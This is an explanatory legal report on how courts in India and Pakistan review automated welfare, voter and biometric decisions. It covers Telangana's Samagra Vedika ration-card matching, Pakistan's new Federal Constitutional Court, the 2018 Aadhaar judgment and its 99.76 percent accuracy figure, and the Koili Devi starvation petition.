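# Judicial review of automated government decisions in South Asian courts

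## How courts in India and Pakistan review government decisions

Judicial review is a court's power to examine whether a government act was lawful and to set it aside if it was not. The constitutions of India and Pakistan give that power to the higher courts. People in both countries have used it to challenge decisions that software makes or largely makes about who receives subsidised food, who may vote, whose land sale the registry accepts and whom the police stop. In this report, an automated decision is one that software makes, or that an official signs without independently examining the software's output. Many of the programs only apply fixed rules or compare lists. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Judges review all these decisions under the same general law they would apply to a clerk's decision.

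Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana, once held a ration card, which lets poor households buy subsidised grain. Officials cancelled it in 2016. In 2021 they refused to renew it because a state program called Samagra Vedika had linked her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owned by a man named Syed Hyder Ali, and families with a four-wheeler cannot hold a card. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), Bee traced the car's real owner through its registration number. The officials accepted that the program had made a mistake, then turned her down again, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much. Any help she could get from a court depends on how the decision was divided between the software and the officials, which court would hear her, what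 legal fault she could show, and what the judges could order.

### How software takes part in a decision

In a fully automated system, the program's output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. *Automated Administration*, Joshi's study of Indian administrative law, describes a 2015 Election Commission programme that compared voter lists with Aadhaar data. Aadhaar is India's 12-digit identity number, which the state links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. If one person's Aadhaar data matched more than one voter record, the software treated the extra record as a duplicate to be removed. A petitioner challenging such a system can ask whether the law let the authority leave the decision to a program at all.

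More often the software flags cases and an official signs the decision. India's public health insurance scheme uses machine learning to pick out suspect claims, and Joshi notes that a flag can start an investigation that ends in rejection. Samagra Vedika also works this way, at least on paper. Telangana's officials could follow the program's result, or depart from it if they supplied reasons and evidence, so they had extra work only when they disagreed with the software. Amnesty International (2024), in a technical explainer on Samagra Vedika, would call any such arrangement "semi-automated" because a human takes part. The wider definition used here suits litigation better, since a signature does not prove that the official considered the case, which a court will want to know.

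A blocking system stops a transaction that the law allows. For example, a land registry's program may reject a deed because of a mark on the record, or a ration shop's device may withhold grain until it authenticates the recipient by matching them to the record stored under their identity number. No official has issued a refusal, so the petitioner has no order to challenge. She has to ask the court to make an official perform a duty, and the official may answer that the software does not allow it.

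Most of the systems depend on data matching, which links records from several databases that appear to describe the same person or household. Exact comparison works badly because clerks spell names differently. Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna". Programs like Samagra Vedika therefore compare the name, address and date of birth in pairs of records, and use machine learning to score how likely the two are to describe one person. If the score is high enough, the program links the records. It doesn't need machine learning to apply the next rule, which denies a card to anyone who owns a car.

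A false match occurs when software treats two different people as one. A missed match occurs when it fails to recognise that two records describe the same person. Lowering the score required for a match produces more false matches and fewer missed ones, and raising it does the reverse. *Data linkage in medical research*, an article on the same technique in health data, sets out two useful measures. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the software finds, and positive predictive value is the share of its links that are correct. These are more informative than other measures because non-matches usually far outnumber matches.

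Suppose a state checks 1,000,000 households against its vehicle register, and 20,000 of them own a car. A program that finds 95 percent of the owners and wrongly links 1 percent of the other households to a car will flag 19,000 owners and 9,800 families without one. About a third of the flagged families do not own a car, even though the program classified almost 99 percent of all households correctly. A judge who hears only the overall accuracy rate cannot tell how many cancellations were mistakes.

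Whether a false match or a missed match does the harm depends on how the matching is used. A false match deprived Bee of rice, and it can also lead to a voter being deleted as a duplicate or the police pursuing the wrong man. At the ration shop, the danger is a missed match, where the device fails to recognise a person's thumb and the family goes home without grain.

### Routes to court

In both countries, people usually challenge government decisions through a writ petition, an application asking a constitutional court to order, quash or forbid an act of government. Article 32 of India's Constitution lets a person go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right. Article 226 gives the High Courts a wider power, covering fundamental rights and "any other purpose", so Bee could also rely there on an ordinary statute such as the food security law. A High Court may decline a petition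 if the statute provides its own appeal. The Supreme Court held in *Whirlpool Corporation v Registrar of Trade Marks* (1998) that a High Court can still hear a petitioner who alleges a breach of fundamental rights, a denial of natural justice or a lack of jurisdiction. The losing party in the High Court can ask the Supreme Court for special leave to appeal.

In Pakistan, Article 199 gives the High Courts a similar power on narrower terms. The petitioner must normally be an "aggrieved person" with no other adequate remedy. The court may order an official to do what the law requires or to stop doing what it forbids, declare an act to be without lawful authority, or enforce a fundamental right. Until November 2025, Article 184(3) also let petitioners go directly to the Supreme Court on questions of public importance about fundamental rights. For years the judges also opened such cases on their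 own motion, without a petitioner.

Low-paid workers seldom sue a state by themselves. Public interest litigation lets someone petition a court on behalf of others without having to show any personal harm. The Indian Supreme Court relaxed the rule on who may sue in *S. P. Gupta v Union of India* (1981), to help people who cannot reach the courts because of poverty or disadvantage. Pakistan's Supreme Court followed in *Benazir Bhutto v Federation of Pakistan* (1988), and soon afterwards, in *Darshan Masih v The State*, it acted on a telegram from bonded brick-kiln workers.

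Petitions on behalf of many people are particularly useful for challenging automated decisions. A single false match looks like a clerical error, but a petition about hundreds of thousands of ration cards can bring the program itself before the court. However, the judges lose sight of individual files and may order a general check when a single petitioner would have wanted her own card back. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify the cancelled cards in the field and report by affidavit, a written statement on oath.

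That order also reflects writ courts' habit of avoiding disputed facts. Judges usually work from affidavits and documents and hear no witnesses, because they are asking whether the authority acted lawfully, not whether they would have made the same decision. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), by Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court, describes the English practice from which the South Asian one descends. English courts ordinarily hear no oral evidence and do not order disclosure of documents in such cases, relying instead on the public authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Indian courts are cautious about deciding disputed facts but are not barred from doing so. In *ABL International v Export Credit Guarantee Corporation* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a High Court may decide a factual question under Article 226 in a suitable case.

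A court can decide who owns a particular car from the registration certificate. It is much harder to decide whether Samagra Vedika makes too many false matches, because Bee would need the code, the data and an expert to interpret them. The state has refused to release the code, saying that the company that built the program has rights over it. Sales, a judge, suggested in a lecture that courts will have to admit more expert evidence, and may have to presume a decision unlawful if the authority cannot explain how its system works. His proposal does not bind courts in India or Pakistan. For now, petitioners have good reason to argue that nobody asked them before the decision was made, rather than that the software is wrong, because a court can decide a procedural complaint from the documents.

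### Who hears constitutional cases in Pakistan

Pakistan has restructured its constitutional courts twice since 2024. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) barred the Supreme Court and the High Courts from making orders on their own initiative that go beyond the contents of an application. It also reserved much constitutional work for special benches. The Judicial Commission of Pakistan selects the members of these benches. When it chooses the Supreme Court's benches, the commission includes the law minister, the attorney-general and four members of parliament as well as judges.

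The second reform went much further. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), in force since 13 November 2025, deleted Article 184 and created a Federal Constitutional Court (FCC). High Courts still hear Article 199 petitions, but where the scheme of constitutional benches is in force, only those benches may hear them. Each provincial assembly decides by resolution whether to adopt the scheme, and parliament decides for Islamabad. Appeals from rulings on these petitions now go to the FCC, and only with its leave. The new Article 175E(3) keeps a version of the old direct route by letting the FCC enforce fundamental rights on a question of public importance if someone files an application. The FCC can also call up, without an application, any pending case that raises a substantial question of constitutional interpretation.

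In Pakistan, the FCC's rulings on law bind every other court, including the Supreme Court, but the Supreme Court's rulings do not bind the FCC. Malik (2026), in *FCC reasserts its status as apex court*, reported a judgment that treats the older Supreme Court case law as persuasive only. A petitioner who relies on decades of precedent about fair hearings can therefore no longer be sure that the FCC will follow it. Under the same judgment, the court grants leave to appeal for a question of law or to prevent a miscarriage of justice. The judgment also cites a rule that anyone seeking review of an FCC decision must deposit 50,000 rupees as security, a sum that alone would deter most people whose welfare cards have been cancelled.

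Other 2026 rulings point in different directions. *FCC faults SHC for judicial overreach* (Malik, 2026) reports that the FCC set aside orders the Sindh High Court had made against police officials on its own motion. *FCC curbs registrar's powers on petitions* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a ruling that favoured petitioners, in which the FCC limited its registrar's power to turn petitions away. The court reasoned that deciding whether a constitutional petition is admissible requires interpreting the Constitution. Relations between the FCC and the Supreme Court remain unsettled. *FCC says its legal observations binding on Supreme Court* (Malik, 2026) describes a prisoners' case in which the FCC called for a record and a Supreme Court bench questioned the order. By early November, neither court had resumed the hearing.

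A challenge to the new structure is unlikely to succeed. The amended Article 239 bars all courts from questioning a constitutional amendment on any ground, and in August 2026 the Supreme Court refused to accept a petition against the 27th Amendment, according to Express News' *سپریم کورٹ میں ستائیسویں آئینی ترمیم کے خلاف درخواست* (2026). A 28th Amendment was under discussion that autumn, but in The Express Tribune's *Khuhro says centre lacks numbers for 28th amendment* (2026), one politician said the federal government lacked the votes.

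People disagree sharply about whether the new courts will rule against the government. The International Commission of Jurists' *New report finds effective “judicial capture” in Pakistan* (2026) concludes that the two amendments placed the highest courts under political control and gravely weakened remedies for rights violations. In The Express Tribune's *Tarar says FCC, SC powers clearly defined* (2026), the law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, defended the changes as the result of lessons learned two decades ago. The Commission acknowledges that judges' appointments had lacked transparency and that courts had at times overstepped. Its finding concerns institutional guarantees, so it cannot show how the FCC would decide a case about software. The text of the 27th Amendment supports part of the Commission's concern, since the President appointed the first FCC judges on the Prime Minister's advice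 and a High Court judge who refuses a transfer now faces removal proceedings.

### The grounds of review

Once a petitioner is in the right court, they must name a legal fault. The most familiar fault is a breach of natural justice, the rule that a person must have notice and a fair hearing before an adverse decision. India's Supreme Court applied the rule to administrative decisions in *A. K. Kraipak v Union of India* (1969), and Pakistan's Supreme Court read it into statutes that do not mention hearings in *University of Dacca v Zakir Ahmed* (1965). A letter naming the car would have let Bee answer before the refusal. Automation tends to remove that chance to answer. Joshi records that India's "faceless" income tax assessments, which began in 2019, went ahead without hearings and were challenged in several High Courts.

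Since 2010, Article 10A of Pakistan's constitution has also expressly guaranteed a person a fair trial and due process, both when their civil rights and obligations are being determined and when they face a criminal charge. In the contempt case against Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani (2012), the Supreme Court explained that a law inconsistent with this right would be void.

Application of mind is the requirement that the official named in the law actually consider the individual case. In *Commissioner of Police v Gordhandas Bhanji* (1951), Bombay's police commissioner had cancelled permission for a cinema because the provincial government told him to. The Indian Supreme Court refused to uphold the cancellation, since the power belonged to the commissioner and he had not exercised it. The same argument fits an official who signs whatever the software flags. The petitioner still has to prove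 that the official did not consider the case, perhaps from a file that contains no reasons or from thousands of identical orders.

Other grounds concern the substance of the decision. Article 14 of India's Constitution guarantees equality, and since *E. P. Royappa v State of Tamil Nadu* (1974) the Supreme Court has read it as a ban on arbitrary state action as well as on unjustified distinctions between people. Article 21 forbids the state to take life or personal liberty except by a procedure established by law. In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978), the Court held that this procedure must be fair, just and reasonable. In *Francis Coralie Mullin v Administrator, Union Territory of Delhi* (1981), it included adequate nutrition among the necessities of life, so Article 21 can apply to ration cards. Pakistan's counterparts are Article 25 on equality and Article 9 on life and liberty.

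How closely judges examine a government decision depends on the test they apply. Under the English test of Wednesbury unreasonableness, a court quashes a decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it. The Indian Supreme Court adopted this test for government contracts in *Tata Cellular v Union of India* (1994). A state's decision to buy a matching program with a modest error rate will usually pass it.

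The legality requirement is stricter for fundamental rights, which the state may limit only under a law that authorises it to do so. In *Kharak Singh v State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), the Indian Supreme Court struck down night-time police visits to a suspect's home because they were based on departmental instructions and no statute authorised them. Anyone the police track with equipment that no legislature has approved can raise the same objection.

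The 2017 privacy judgment, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, combined that requirement with proportionality. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, and the government replied that the Constitution contained no right to privacy. Nine judges held unanimously that it does. They wrote six opinions. The leading one, which Justice D. Y. Chandrachud wrote for four of the judges, allows the state to limit privacy only if a law authorises the limit, the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate to it. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added a demand for procedural safeguards against abuse. The judgment left the lawfulness of Aadhaar to a later bench.

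The full proportionality test, which the Indian Supreme Court set out in *Modern Dental College v State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016), requires that a limit on a right have a proper aim, serve that aim, be necessary and not do harm out of proportion to its benefit. Keeping car owners off the ration list is a proper aim, and data matching plausibly serves it. The state would have more difficulty showing necessity, because a letter or a home visit before each cancellation might save nearly as much money with far fewer mistakes. A court would then weigh the remaining savings against the harm to families who lose food. The state has to justify the limit at each stage, whereas under Wednesbury the petitioner has to show that the decision was absurd.

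### What a court can order

A ruling that a cancellation was illegal does not by itself restore the cardholder's rations. The table below lists the main orders a court can make, roughly from the mildest to the most far-reaching, and how each would affect the cardholder.

| Order | Effect |
|---|---|
| Notice to the government | The state must reply; the card stays cancelled |
| Interim order | The court restores the card or halts further cancellations while the case is pending, without settling whether the act was lawful |
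| Direction to verify or report | Officials must check the facts and account for what they did |
| Declaration | The court states that the cancellation had no legal basis |
| Quashing order (certiorari) | The cancellation falls, but the authority may decide again |
| Order to act or refrain (mandamus, prohibition) | An official must issue the card, or must stop using an unlawful procedure |
| Compensation | The state pays for a breach of a fundamental right, as in *Rudul Sah v State of Bihar* (1983) |
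| Guidelines and continuing supervision | The court sets general rules and keeps the case open to check compliance |
| Striking down a rule or law | The provision loses its force for everyone |

Quashing a decision can achieve less than a petitioner hopes, since the authority may send the right notice, run the same program on the same data and reach the same result. The interim order is often very important, because a judgment may take five years and a family needs food in the meantime.

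Article 142 also gives the Indian Supreme Court, but not the High Courts, the power to make any order necessary for "complete justice" in a case before it. The court could use this power to set a deadline for restoring every wrongly cancelled card or to create a hearing procedure that no statute provides. It held in *Supreme Court Bar Association v Union of India* (1998) that it cannot use the power to override substantive law. In Pakistan, Article 187 now gives an equivalent power to both the FCC and the Supreme Court, but since the 26th Amendment a court can use it only within jurisdiction it already has.

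## The 2018 Supreme Court judgment on Aadhaar and welfare

On 26 September 2018, after 38 days of hearings, five judges of the Supreme Court of India ruled on whether the state could make food rations and other welfare depend on Aadhaar. The 2017 privacy judgment had left this question to a later bench. In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, four of the five judges upheld the requirement, relying on a figure for the accuracy of fingerprint checks and on a promise that nobody entitled to food would go without it.

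### Buying grain with a fingerprint

In many states the dealer at a ration shop has a handheld device with a fingerprint scanner, and a purchase goes like this:

1. The dealer enters the household's ration card number. The device lists the family members whose Aadhaar numbers the state has linked to the card.
2. One of them puts a finger on the scanner. The device encrypts the scan and sends it over the mobile network with that person's 12-digit number.
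3. The request travels through an approved intermediary to the central database of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar.
4. UIDAI's software compares the scan with the fingerprints it holds under that number, scores how similar they are, and answers yes or no.
5. After a yes, the device records the sale and the dealer hands over the grain.

*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that every authentication request must contain an Aadhaar number. The system can therefore confirm that a person is who she claims to be, but it cannot search for the owner of an unknown fingerprint. Fingerprints can be matched without machine learning, by comparing the points where ridges end or split, but the face recognition that UIDAI offers as an alternative does use it.

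The check can fail at several points. Age and manual work wear down fingerprints, which is why the government, in an answer to the Parliament of India, recommended face authentication for older people and labourers. Without a signal, the machine gets no response. UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, told the judges that poor connectivity and faulty machines made a perfect success rate impossible, according to The Quint's *100% Aadhaar Authentication Success Not Possible, Admits UIDAI CEO*. Other failures come from office records made long before the purchase. If a clerk typed a neighbour's Aadhaar number into the family's record, the family member's fingerprint will not match. If nobody linked a number to the ration card, the dealer has no one to select. A family also cannot complete the check if its only linked member is bedridden or working in another city.

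### What Section 7 requires

Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act 2016 applies to subsidies, benefits and services paid for from the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. Before providing any of these to someone, the central or a state government may require her to authenticate her identity, prove that she has an Aadhaar number, or apply for one if she has none. A 2019 amendment, which appears in Indian Kanoon's *Section 7 in The Aadhaar Act, 2016* (2016), extended the rule to state-funded schemes.

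The section's one safeguard requires the government to offer "alternate and viable means of identification" to anyone UIDAI has not assigned a number. It does not cover people who have a number but whose fingerprints fail to match, although in practice such people are the most likely to leave the shop without grain.

### The majority's reasoning

Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for himself and two colleagues, and Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed in a separate opinion. Sikri accepted that Aadhaar, though officially voluntary, was compulsory for anyone who needed welfare. He rejected the government's argument that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, so the state had to justify the intrusion.

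The majority readily found the legality requirement met, because Parliament had passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. UIDAI had run the project since 2009 on an executive notification alone, but the majority accepted that the Act retrospectively validated those years.

Sikri then applied the steps of the proportionality test in order. Aadhaar's aim was to get welfare to the people entitled to it, and he linked this to the Court's earlier orders treating food as part of the right to life. The petitioners did not seriously dispute this aim.

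On suitability, he reasoned that authentication stops people from collecting benefits under several names or invented ones. The Attorney General had supplied reports of large losses. Auditors had found 1.93 crore (19.3 million) bogus ration cards in 13 states in 2000, and the Planning Commission estimated in 2005 that 16.67 percent of the grain was diverted through cards for people who did not exist. Those reports are good evidence of a problem before Aadhaar, but they cannot establish that fingerprint checks solved it. An identity check also cannot stop a dealer from authenticating a customer correctly and then giving her four kilograms of rice instead of five.

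The necessity step is one short paragraph. Sikri concluded from past fraud that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and added that the petitioners had been unable to suggest one when the judges repeatedly asked. Two paragraphs later, however, he recorded their argument that other methods of identification were available. The government's own evidence also suggested an alternative. Four states removed 37 lakh (3.7 million) fake or ineligible cards between July 2006 and July 2010, before UIDAI issued its first number in September 2010. The majority did not ask why that kind of checking could not continue.

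Sikri called balancing the most important step. He found the intrusion on privacy small, because UIDAI collects little information and does not learn where or why a person authenticates. He weighed that intrusion against the same person's right to food and a decent life. He wrote that both rights protect dignity and that the Act struck a fair balance between them.

This reasoning assumes that people who give their fingerprints receive grain in return. Someone whose fingerprint does not match loses some privacy and gets no grain. Sikri should have weighed that loss in the proportionality test, but he considered exclusion only after finishing it, among what he called "incidental aspects".

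He also misunderstood how often people had to authenticate. He wrote that most schemes needed "only one time verification", a few needed it annually, and only the fertiliser subsidy needed it at every purchase. But Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, was already asking for a fingerprint at each monthly ration purchase, which gave families many more chances to fail the check than a single verification would. The contents list of Supreme Court Observer's *Written Submission of KVV* (2021) shows that the petitioners had challenged compulsory authentication "at the point of use" as a separate ground.

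### The 99.76 percent figure

The petitioners argued that fingerprint matching is probabilistic and will always reject some genuine people. UIDAI claimed a biometric accuracy of 99.76 percent. The petitioners took the failure rate as 0.232 percent and calculated that 27.6 lakh (2.76 million) of the more than 110 crore (1.1 billion) people enrolled would be excluded. Sikri responded that if the Court shelved Aadhaar, "99.76% beneficiaries are going to suffer". Both the petitioners and Sikri treated the technology's accuracy rate as the share of people it serves.

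The majority cited no test or survey for the figure it used when discussing exclusion. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Supreme Court described a 2012 study in rural areas that found 96.5 percent accuracy with a person's best finger and 99.3 percent with two. The judgment also gives a figure of "over 99.86%" in its account of de-duplication, the check at enrolment that a new applicant is not already in the database.

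UIDAI itself had given the judges much worse figures. According to the legal news site Bar and Bench, UIDAI said in a written answer that 6 percent of fingerprint authentications and 8.54 percent of iris authentications failed. The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* reported that one of Pandey's slides put the success rate for government services at 88 percent in 2018, down from 96.4 percent in 2013. UIDAI replied that a failed authentication did not mean a refusal, because agencies had to have another way of identifying the person. That distinction is fair, but it also means that neither the 12 percent failure rate nor the 99.76 percent accuracy figure shows how many people went without food.

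### Disputed facts and government promises

The petitioners also relied on research by individuals and non-governmental organisations. The government challenged this research, and Sikri concluded that it raised disputed questions of fact. He was unwilling to invalidate an Act of Parliament on untested material, and wrote that the project "cannot be crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some". Bhushan noted that the Court had seen nothing to indicate that more people were failing to receive benefits than before the Act. He thought some denials were to be expected in a scheme covering the whole country.

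Writ courts are usually reluctant to settle disputed facts, and the petitioners had weakened their position by adopting UIDAI's accuracy figure. Under proportionality, though, the state has to justify limiting a right, and the petitioners argued that it had not done so. The majority refused to act on the petitioners' studies because they were untested, but accepted an equally untested figure from UIDAI. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* criticises the judges for taking official assurances at face value, and *Questions of Fact* (2018), from the French research institute Ifri, uses the case to question how the Court conducts judicial review. In the right-to-food litigation, which Sikri cited at length, the Court had appointed commissioners to find out whether food was reaching people, and it could have done the same here before ruling.

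The Court relied on the government's assurances. The Attorney General, K. K. Venugopal, said that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed. Scroll.in's *100% Aadhaar authentication is not possible* reported that Pandey told the bench the dealer would enter such a person in an exception register and serve her anyway. Government lawyers added that Section 7 allowed another form of identification after a failed match, although its safeguard covers only people without an Aadhaar number. They also produced a UIDAI circular of 24 October 2017 on handling failures. According to Sikri, this "takes care of the problem".

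The majority recorded Venugopal's statement and insisted that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because of age, injury or disability. The CAG, India's national auditor, later listed this among the Court's directions. A person turned away could therefore cite it in a High Court. But the judges only called it "appropriate" for the regulations to provide other means of identification. They set no deadline and required no report on how many people the shops refused. In 2019 parliament amended the Act to protect children from being refused after a failed authentication, but it did not extend this protection to adults.

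### Chandrachud's dissent

Justice Chandrachud, who had written the leading opinion in 2017, would have struck down the whole Act. He considered exclusion in the proportionality analysis, so the refusal of food to some people counted against the scheme. Evidence was available in the government's own Economic Survey of 2016–17, which reported estimated authentication failure rates of 49 percent in Jharkhand and 37 percent in Rajasthan.

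He considered no failure rate acceptable for food benefits, because a family that misses its ration may go hungry or starve. Bar and Bench quoted his warning that people's dignity and rights cannot depend on algorithms or probabilities. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* records his conclusion that denying social security benefits "is violative of human dignity". He also held that the state had not shown why less intrusive ways of identifying people would fail.

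A standard of zero failures, read literally, would rule out paper ration cards too. The Planning Commission report that the government cited found that identification errors were excluding genuine households before Aadhaar. The dissent is more persuasive as an argument about who should bear the consequences of a technical error. If the state knows that some fingerprints will not match, it can write a fallback into the law before making scanning compulsory, rather than leaving each family to find an official who knows about the circular.

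Chandrachud also objected to how parliament passed the Act. The government had introduced it as a money bill, financial legislation that the upper house cannot block. The majority accepted this because the Act's main provision concerned welfare spending. Chandrachud called the use of a money bill a fraud on the Constitution, in a passage reproduced in The Wire's *Why Justice Chandrachud Believes Aadhaar is Unconstitutional*.

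### What survived, and the review petitions

The table sets out the main results. To "read down" a provision is to interpret it narrowly so that it remains valid.

| The majority | Provision or practice |
|---|---|
| upheld | Section 7 for welfare schemes; enrolments made before the Act; passage of the Act as a money bill; the duty to link Aadhaar to income tax records |
| read down | Section 7, so that it excludes earned pensions, school admissions and examination bodies; Section 33(1), so that a court must hear a person before ordering disclosure of her information; Section 57, so that any further use by the state needs a law |
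| struck down | Private companies' use of authentication under Section 57; disclosure for national security on a joint secretary's direction; storage of authentication records beyond six months; compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones |

The majority struck down the rule requiring bank accounts to be linked to Aadhaar because freezing an unlinked account was disproportionate and deprived the holder of her property. It did not apply the same reasoning to families whose rations stop. The telecommunications circular on phones failed because no law backed it. The Court was strict where the state had acted without a statute or extended Aadhaar to ordinary commerce, but much more lenient about its use in welfare.

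Several parties asked the Court to review the judgment. In January 2021, in *Beghar Foundation v Justice K. S. Puttaswamy*, five judges dismissed the petitions by four to one. The disagreement concerned whether the Aadhaar Act qualified as a money bill, and nobody reopened the question of how many people had lost food rations. In 2019 another bench had doubted the 2018 reasoning on the money bill and referred the issue to seven judges. Chandrachud, again dissenting, wanted to keep the petitions pending until they ruled. The majority held that a later change in the law was no ground for review.

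### Why a failure rate is not an exclusion rate

In a hypothetical month, 1,000 households visit their ration shops, and each is allowed three attempts to match a fingerprint. In the first case, every attempt has the same 12 percent chance of failing. In the second, 30 households have no member whose fingerprints will ever match, and each attempt by the other households has a 4 percent chance of failing.

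| | Failures spread evenly | Failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 1,134 | about 1,100 |
| Failed attempts | about 136 | about 130 |
| Failure rate per attempt | 12% | about 12% |
| Households refused | about 2 | about 30 |

UIDAI's records would contain almost the same failure rate in both cases, but in the second, about fifteen times as many families would go without grain, and they would be largely the same families every month. India's ration scheme covers about 800 million people. If every household were the same size, about 1.4 million people would be refused in a month in the first case and about 24 million in the second. Real failures are probably closer to the second case, because worn fingers do not recover between attempts.

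A per-attempt rate also misses people who never reach the scanner. If there is no signal, or no number linked to the card, UIDAI receives no request and records no failure. But someone who fails three times can still get grain if the dealer uses the exception register properly. Only a survey that asks households whether they received their grain can show how many went without.

### What surveys and an experiment found

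Before the judgment, Jean Drèze, Nazar Khalid, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi surveyed about 900 households in Jharkhand for *Aadhaar and Food Security in Jharkhand* (2017). In villages where authentication was compulsory, about 20 percent of households could not get their rations, almost five times the share in other villages. The study's weakness is that the government chose where to introduce the authentication devices, so the villages may have differed in other ways.

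A larger survey suggested much lower exclusion. For the *State of Aadhaar Report 2017–18*, the research organisation IDinsight interviewed nearly 3,000 rural households in Andhra Pradesh, Rajasthan and West Bengal. Between 0.8 and 2.2 percent of ration beneficiaries, depending on the state, went without rations for reasons connected with Aadhaar. That still amounted to about 2 million people a month across the three states. Other problems, such as shops without stock, excluded more people than Aadhaar did. The surveys differ partly because IDinsight's figures for Aadhaar cover only exclusion it caused, while the 20 percent figure in Jharkhand covered every household that went without.

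The best evidence on cause and effect comes from Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. The economists worked with Jharkhand's government, which was about to introduce fingerprint checks in areas with some 15 million beneficiaries. They randomly selected 87 of 132 sub-districts to start first and used the other 45 for comparison. They then interviewed a sample of about 3,800 cardholding households to measure leakage, the difference between the grain the government had sent to the shops and what households had received.

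Authentication on its own did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before, though buying it took slightly more time and money. Just under a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card at the start, and the value of what they received fell by about 10 percent, a loss that an average across all beneficiaries would not have shown.

In mid-2017 the state made a second change. It began using the devices' sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and deducted that amount from the next delivery. Until then it had sent dealers their full allocation every month, whatever they had sold. Leakage dropped substantially. But dealers who had already sold their stock illegally did not have the grain shown in the records, and they passed part of the shortage on to customers. Over the whole reform period, 1.5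 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

From UIDAI's accuracy figure, the petitioners calculated that 2.76 million people were excluded across India. The study's figure for Jharkhand alone, which has under 3 percent of the country's population, was close to that. The two figures measure different things, since many of the Jharkhand losses resulted from the deductions and not from a failed fingerprint. Even so, they make it hard to describe exclusion as a matter of isolated cases. The study first appeared after the judgment, so the judges could not have used it, but they could have ordered a survey on its central question in 2018.

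### The dispute over savings

The government's strongest argument is that fraud also takes food from the poor. In November 2020 the food ministry announced that states had cancelled 4.39 crore (43.9 million) bogus ration cards since 2013, and it credited digitised records and Aadhaar. A 2025 study by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation, which the government publicised, estimated that paying and checking benefits electronically had saved a total of 3.48 lakh crore (3.48 trillion) rupees, more than half of it in food subsidies.

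Critics dispute what these figures measure. Cancelling a card saves money only if the state does not give the place to someone else, and the ministry said in the same announcement that states regularly issue new cards to eligible families within a fixed quota. Some cancelled cards may also have belonged to real families that had not linked their Aadhaar numbers in time. For cooking gas, the national auditor found in 2016 that lower world prices accounted for more than 90 percent of the subsidy reduction that the government had presented as savings from its reform.

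The Attorney General cited as evidence a 2012 cost-benefit analysis of Aadhaar, which estimated that 12 percent of spending on a rural jobs programme was lost to leakage. The analysis assumed that paying wages through Aadhaar-enabled accounts would recover 5 percentage points of this and automating attendance records the other 7. These savings were forecasts, and by 2018 the judges could have asked how much had actually been recovered.

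In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors objected that public summaries of the Jharkhand experiment made it sound as if it had proved that fingerprint checks cut leakage. They are right about the randomised part, which found no such effect. Leakage fell after the state began deducting unsold stock, and the evidence for that fall is a comparison over time. The comparison still deserves weight, because the drop was large and came when the rule changed. If most of the benefit came from holding dealers to their sales records, a court could ask, at the necessity step that Sikri passed over quickly, whether the state needed a fingerprint for every sale or whether a smart card would have produced good enough records.

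## Later Indian cases on people shut out by Aadhaar checks

The 2018 majority relied on an assurance that nobody entitled to food would lose it because an identity check had failed. Anyone who did could still sue without asking the judges to reconsider Aadhaar as a whole. One such petition, filed by Koili Devi of Jharkhand after her 11-year-old daughter died, was already before the Supreme Court when it ruled.

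### Koili Devi v. Union of India

Santoshi Kumari died on 28 September 2017 in Karimati, a village in Simdega district. Her family are Dalits, at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Her mother said that on the last day the house had nothing but tea and salt. According to HRLN's *Starvation deaths*, an account by the lawyers' group that brought the case, the family's rations stopped in March 2017 because their ration card, which had no Aadhaar number linked to it, was cancelled.

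The central government had made Aadhaar compulsory for subsidised grain in February of that year, as the Centre for Financial Accountability notes. HuffPost India (2017) reported that the ration dealer turned the family away because their card was not linked to Aadhaar, and that the block office, the local arm of the administration, confirmed to activists that the card had been cancelled. The activists explained the circumstances and applied for a new card, which arrived two weeks after Santoshi's death.

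DW describes a blanket cancellation in which the state set a deadline for linking ration cards to Aadhaar and assumed that any card not linked by then was fake. This involved no machine learning, but it still counts as an automated decision if nobody checks whether the family behind the card exists. HuffPost India also reported that Koili Devi's family had no Aadhaar cards. If so, Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act entitled them to another form of identification.

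Officials said Santoshi had died of malaria. According to The Week (2021), the central government told the Court that reports suggested the deaths in the petition were not due to starvation, and that nobody had been denied food for lack of a valid Aadhaar card. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what the block office told the activists. Human Rights Watch (2018) also reports that in October 2017, just after Santoshi's death, the government told states not to refuse grain to eligible families merely because they had no Aadhaar number or had not linked it. The cause of death matters for compensation, but it is hard to establish because hunger and malaria can both contribute to the same death. A court could more easily decide whether officials had warned the family before cancelling the card, since it would need only the file.

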